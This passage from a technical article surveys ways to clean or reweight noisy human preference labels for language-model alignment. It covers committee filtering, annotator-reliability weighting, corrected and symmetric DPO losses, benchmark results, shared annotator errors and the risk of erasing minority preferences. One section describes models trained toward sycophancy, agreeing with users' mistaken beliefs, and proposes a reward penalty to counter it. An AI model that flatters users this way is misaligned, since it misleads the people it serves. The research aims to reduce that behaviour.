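| GPT-4o alone, reverse | 5.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Preference strength, remove | 6.3 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Preference strength, reverse | 5.2 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
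| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |

Removing labels usually worked better than reversing them. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged, they found many greetings, vague questions and requests such as asking for product descriptions without providing any product data. Reversing the label on such a pair doesn't make the pair informative, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

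The committee also did better than GPT-4o alone. Yeh and Li attribute this to pairs in which both answers are harmful. A single judge still has to pick a winner, so it keeps about half of these pairs, while a committee splits its votes and is more likely to remove them. This can't fully explain the result, because if six models each voted at random, at least four would vote against the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than a single judge, which would remove about half.

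The method in the last row of the table ignores the labels and keeps the prompts to which a tagging model assigns the most tags. It clearly beat no cleaning on two datasets and roughly matched it on the other two. Of the results in the table, this one is the hardest to explain if cleaning works by removing wrong labels. As with AlpaGasus, a filter can improve a model by changing the mix of examples. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without a ground truth, they can't measure how many wrong labels a method finds or how many good ones it discards.

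### Weighting annotators by reliability

When several people have judged each pair, a developer can estimate how reliable each of them is. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, call their version Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, or RGPO. It assumes that each pair has a hidden true preference, which can be A, B or a tie. For each annotator, it keeps a table of how often they give each verdict when the truth is A, B or a tie. It then works as follows:

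1. Using the current tables, estimate how likely each possible truth is for every pair, given the votes.
2. Using those estimates, update every annotator's table.
3. Repeat until the numbers settle, then label each pair with its most likely truth and drop the ties.
4. Give each pair a training weight that depends on how strongly the reliable annotators agree.

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and prefers A, while two others are each right 60% of the time and prefer B. If we ignore ties and assume that A and B are equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1. RGPO would label A the winner, although a majority vote would choose B.

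RGPO would give the pair a low training weight because the annotators disagree. But the weights range from 0.5 to nearly 1, so even an evenly split pair counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues report that RGPO improves on standard training methods, but it needs several judgments per pair and a record of who made each one, which many public datasets lack. They also argue that it doesn't unfairly penalize people who judge ambiguous pairs. However, the tables don't record how hard each pair is, so someone who receives mostly hard pairs could still look careless.

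### Correcting the loss

A developer with only one label per pair can leave the labels alone and change what training does with them. Write L(A, B) for the ordinary DPO loss on a label that says A beat B, and suppose that a share e of labels, below one half, are random flips. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the ordinary loss with this one:

Corrected loss = [ (1 − e) · L(chosen, rejected) − e · L(rejected, chosen) ] / (1 − 2e)

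To see why it works, suppose A is really the better answer. The label says so with probability 1 − e, and the corrected loss is then [(1 − e) · L(A, B) − e · L(B, A)] / (1 − 2e). With probability e, the label says the opposite, and A and B swap places in the formula. In the average of the two cases, the L(B, A) terms cancel:

Average = [ (1 − e)² − e² ] · L(A, B) / (1 − 2e) = L(A, B)

The last step holds because (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e. The average loss is therefore the same as it would be with clean labels.

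At e = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 on the recorded label and −0.33 on its opposite. If the model currently gives A a 75% chance of winning, L(A, B) is 0.29 and L(B, A) is 1.39. The corrected loss is −0.08 when the label correctly favors A and 1.75 when it wrongly favors B. The average is 0.8 × (−0.08) + 0.2 × 1.75 ≈ 0.29, the same as the loss on the correct label.

The drawback is that each label has a more extreme effect. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the trained model's error grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e), which is 1.7 at 20% noise and 5 at 40%. Because of the negative term, the loss on a single label also keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in it. With one label per pair, a large model could lower its loss by memorizing the labels, including the wrong ones.

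Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell adapted to DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO or cDPO, adds the second term instead of subtracting it. At e = 0.2, it puts a weight of 0.8 on the recorded label and 0.2 on its opposite. This stops the model from becoming too sure of any label, but it doesn't undo the effect of the flips. With unlimited data, a true preference of 90% and 20% random flips, the methods would learn the following:

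| Labels and loss | Learned preference | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, plain DPO | 90% | 2.20 |
| Flipped labels, plain DPO | 74% | 1.05 |
| Flipped labels, label smoothing | 64% | 0.59 |
| Flipped labels, corrected loss | 90% | 2.20 |

The correction needs the right error rate e, which developers rarely know. Wang and colleagues, whose *Unbiased Alignment* paper tested uniform flips, propose a different corrected loss that largely ignores a label once the model's prediction strongly contradicts it. They prove that this loss still has the right solution if the developer overestimates e. But the proof assumes that, without mistakes, everyone would choose the same response in each pair, which is not true of matters of taste.

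The sigmoid loss can be used without knowing the error rate e. If z is the score gap in favour of the labelled winner, the loss is ℓ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(z)), so ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = 1. Random flips therefore turn the loss into (1 − 2e) · ℓ(z) + e, which has its minimum in the same place. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, show that losses with this symmetry preserve the order of the answers, though not the size of the gaps between them.

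### Clean, flipped or a tie

Those losses treat all labels alike. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) instead classifies each label during training as clean, flipped or a tie. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, the method measures how far the model has moved toward the labelled winner in each pair and compares this with the recent average for other pairs. A value well above the average counts as evidence that the label is clean, a value well below it suggests a flip, and a value near it suggests a tie.

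The program then mixes three losses according to this evidence. One reinforces the label, one reverses it, and one pulls the two answers' scores together. When the evidence is unclear, the method stays close to ordinary DPO.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against plain DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. With one small Qwen model, however, it won only 42.5% of comparisons on MT-Bench.

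The method has two weaknesses. It scores each pair relative to the average, so even in a clean dataset some pairs would fall below the average and look partly flipped. It also uses the preferences the model has learned so far as evidence, so a mistake the model learns early can make correct labels look wrong.

### What do the small gains mean?

Nishimori and colleagues compared several losses on 20,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. They flipped up to 40% of the labels, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and had GPT-4o mini compare its answers with reference answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the model won. ROPO's loss combines the ordinary loss and the sigmoid loss.

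| Loss | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 |
| Label smoothing | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| Corrected loss | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 |

With 40% of labels flipped, the corrected loss was only 0.1 points better than plain DPO, even though it used the exact flip rate. The sigmoid loss was 2.5 points better than plain DPO, but it was already 1.3 points better with no added flips, so about half of its lead may have nothing to do with resisting the added noise. The researchers generated the answers ten times, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

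The gains were small partly because plain DPO lost only 4.9 points at 40% noise, which left little to repair. A correction mainly restores the score gaps that random flips shrink, and a developer can get much of the same effect by increasing the optimization pressure.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) reports a larger gain. On Anthropic's data with 40% of the preference labels flipped, the corrected loss beat plain DPO in 41% of comparisons and lost in 19%, with the rest tied. Label smoothing beat plain DPO in 13% and lost in 22%. The corrected loss trains the model toward wider score gaps than plain DPO does, while label smoothing trains it toward narrower ones, so these results may partly reflect how far each model moved from its starting behaviour, which the comparison didn't control for.

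Qu and colleagues' own method learns a weight for each pair, which should be lower when the label is wrong. This worked well on Reddit summaries with 20% of labels flipped, where the weights averaged 0.72 for intact labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. On Anthropic's data with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.519 and 0.498, so the method barely distinguished the two. Its win rate against plain DPO was still about as high as that of the best other method. A better win rate is therefore poor evidence that a method has identified which labels are wrong.

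These tests also flipped every label with the same probability, whereas Xu and colleagues designed their Flipping-Aware DPO for errors that depend on the prompt and answers. Researchers also have no agreed standard for robustness. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* requires a loss to give the same trained model even under severe label noise, and proves that no earlier alignment method meets this requirement.

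### Why shared errors survive

Suppose 70% of annotators wrongly believe that Dar es Salaam is Tanzania's capital and choose it over Dodoma. A vote among reward models trained on data from people with the same belief will confirm their labels. RGPO will rate the annotators who chose Dodoma as unreliable. PLC-DPO may learn the majority's answer during its warm-up and then treat the Dodoma labels as flips. The corrected loss with e = 0.2 will turn the 70% preference into (0.7 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 83%, which makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

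A better formula can't solve this, because the labels would look the same if Dar es Salaam were the capital and 30% of annotators had made a mistake. Nishimori and colleagues suggest that their approach covers some systematic errors, such as when an annotator always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's. But their guarantee requires error rates below 50%, and this annotator's error rate is 100% on comparisons where GPT-3.5 gives the better answer.

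Correcting an error that the labels share requires outside information, such as an expert's verdict or a reliable source. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, adding a set of clean labels gave no consistent advantage. But the errors were randomly flipped labels, which a model can often average out without clean ones, so the result doesn't show that expert labels are useless.

### A penalty on agreement

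If a developer already knows which way annotators lean, it can correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues propose this for sycophancy, by subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ(x) · g(x, y)

As before, g is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for any other. The penalty λ(x) is the smallest one that stops training from making agreement more common on that prompt than it was in the starting model. Under the ideal formula for RLHF, it works out as:

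λ(x) = (1/k) · log(m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average weight that training gives to agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average weight it gives to other answers. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training won't increase agreement and the penalty is zero. In the earlier example, agreeing answers scored 0.41 higher, and training at k = 5 raised agreement from 50% to 88%. A penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 50%.

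This is more targeted than deleting labels because it leaves the rest of the reward unchanged, but it needs a detector that reliably recognises when an answer agrees with the user. Suppose the detector misses one in five agreeing answers. Those answers keep their full reward, so training favours them, and agreement rises to 70% instead of staying at 50%. Nearly half of the model's answers would then contain undetected agreement, compared with a tenth before training.

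The detector must also identify when the user is wrong, or it will penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right. The developer again needs knowledge that the labels don't contain. Even a perfect detector would only stop sycophancy from growing during this stage, and some models already agree too readily after supervised tuning.

### Does cleaning erase minority views?

Cleaning methods can't easily tell a mistake from an unusual preference. For example, Pan and colleagues designed SelectiveRM to leave out labels that contradict the consensus among similar examples. Such a label could be a mistake, but it could also be the considered judgment of someone from a small group.

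Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a detailed answer and 20% prefer a short one, and nobody has made a mistake. If a filter removes three-quarters of the minority's labels, the recorded preference for the detailed answer rises from 80% to 94% and the score gap doubles from 1.39 to 2.77. At k = 4, the odds in favour of the detailed answer rise from 256 to 1 to more than 65,000 to 1. The corrected loss can have the same effect without deleting any labels, because it treats the minority's labels as flips.

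Filtering can also remove hard cases, where people disagree most and a model may have the most to learn. Wang and colleagues' experiments with preference strength give this concern some support. When they trained reward models on one-tenth of the data at a time, the tenth with the clearest preferences did not produce the best model.

In defense of these methods, many of the pairs that Yeh and Li inspected had poor prompts, and removing a prompt such as a vague greeting doesn't suppress anyone's opinion. Huang and colleagues say their hidden true preference is a statistical summary of conflicting judgments, not a claim that only one answer is correct. Their method also reduces the weight of disputed pairs instead of discarding them all.

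The reply about poor prompts is convincing for the pairs it describes, but 50 pairs from one dataset can't show what a filter removes from other datasets. Huang and colleagues' reply is weaker, because training still uses a single winner for each pair, whatever the researchers call that winner. Lowering a pair's weight also doesn't help people whose preference was outvoted.

Developers could reduce the risk by keeping the original labels and checking whether a filter removes more judgments from some groups of annotators than from others. They could also have people review a sample of the removed pairs before training. Developers can reasonably remove labels that the reviewers find to be mistakes, but they shouldn't automatically filter out labels that reflect differences in taste or values.
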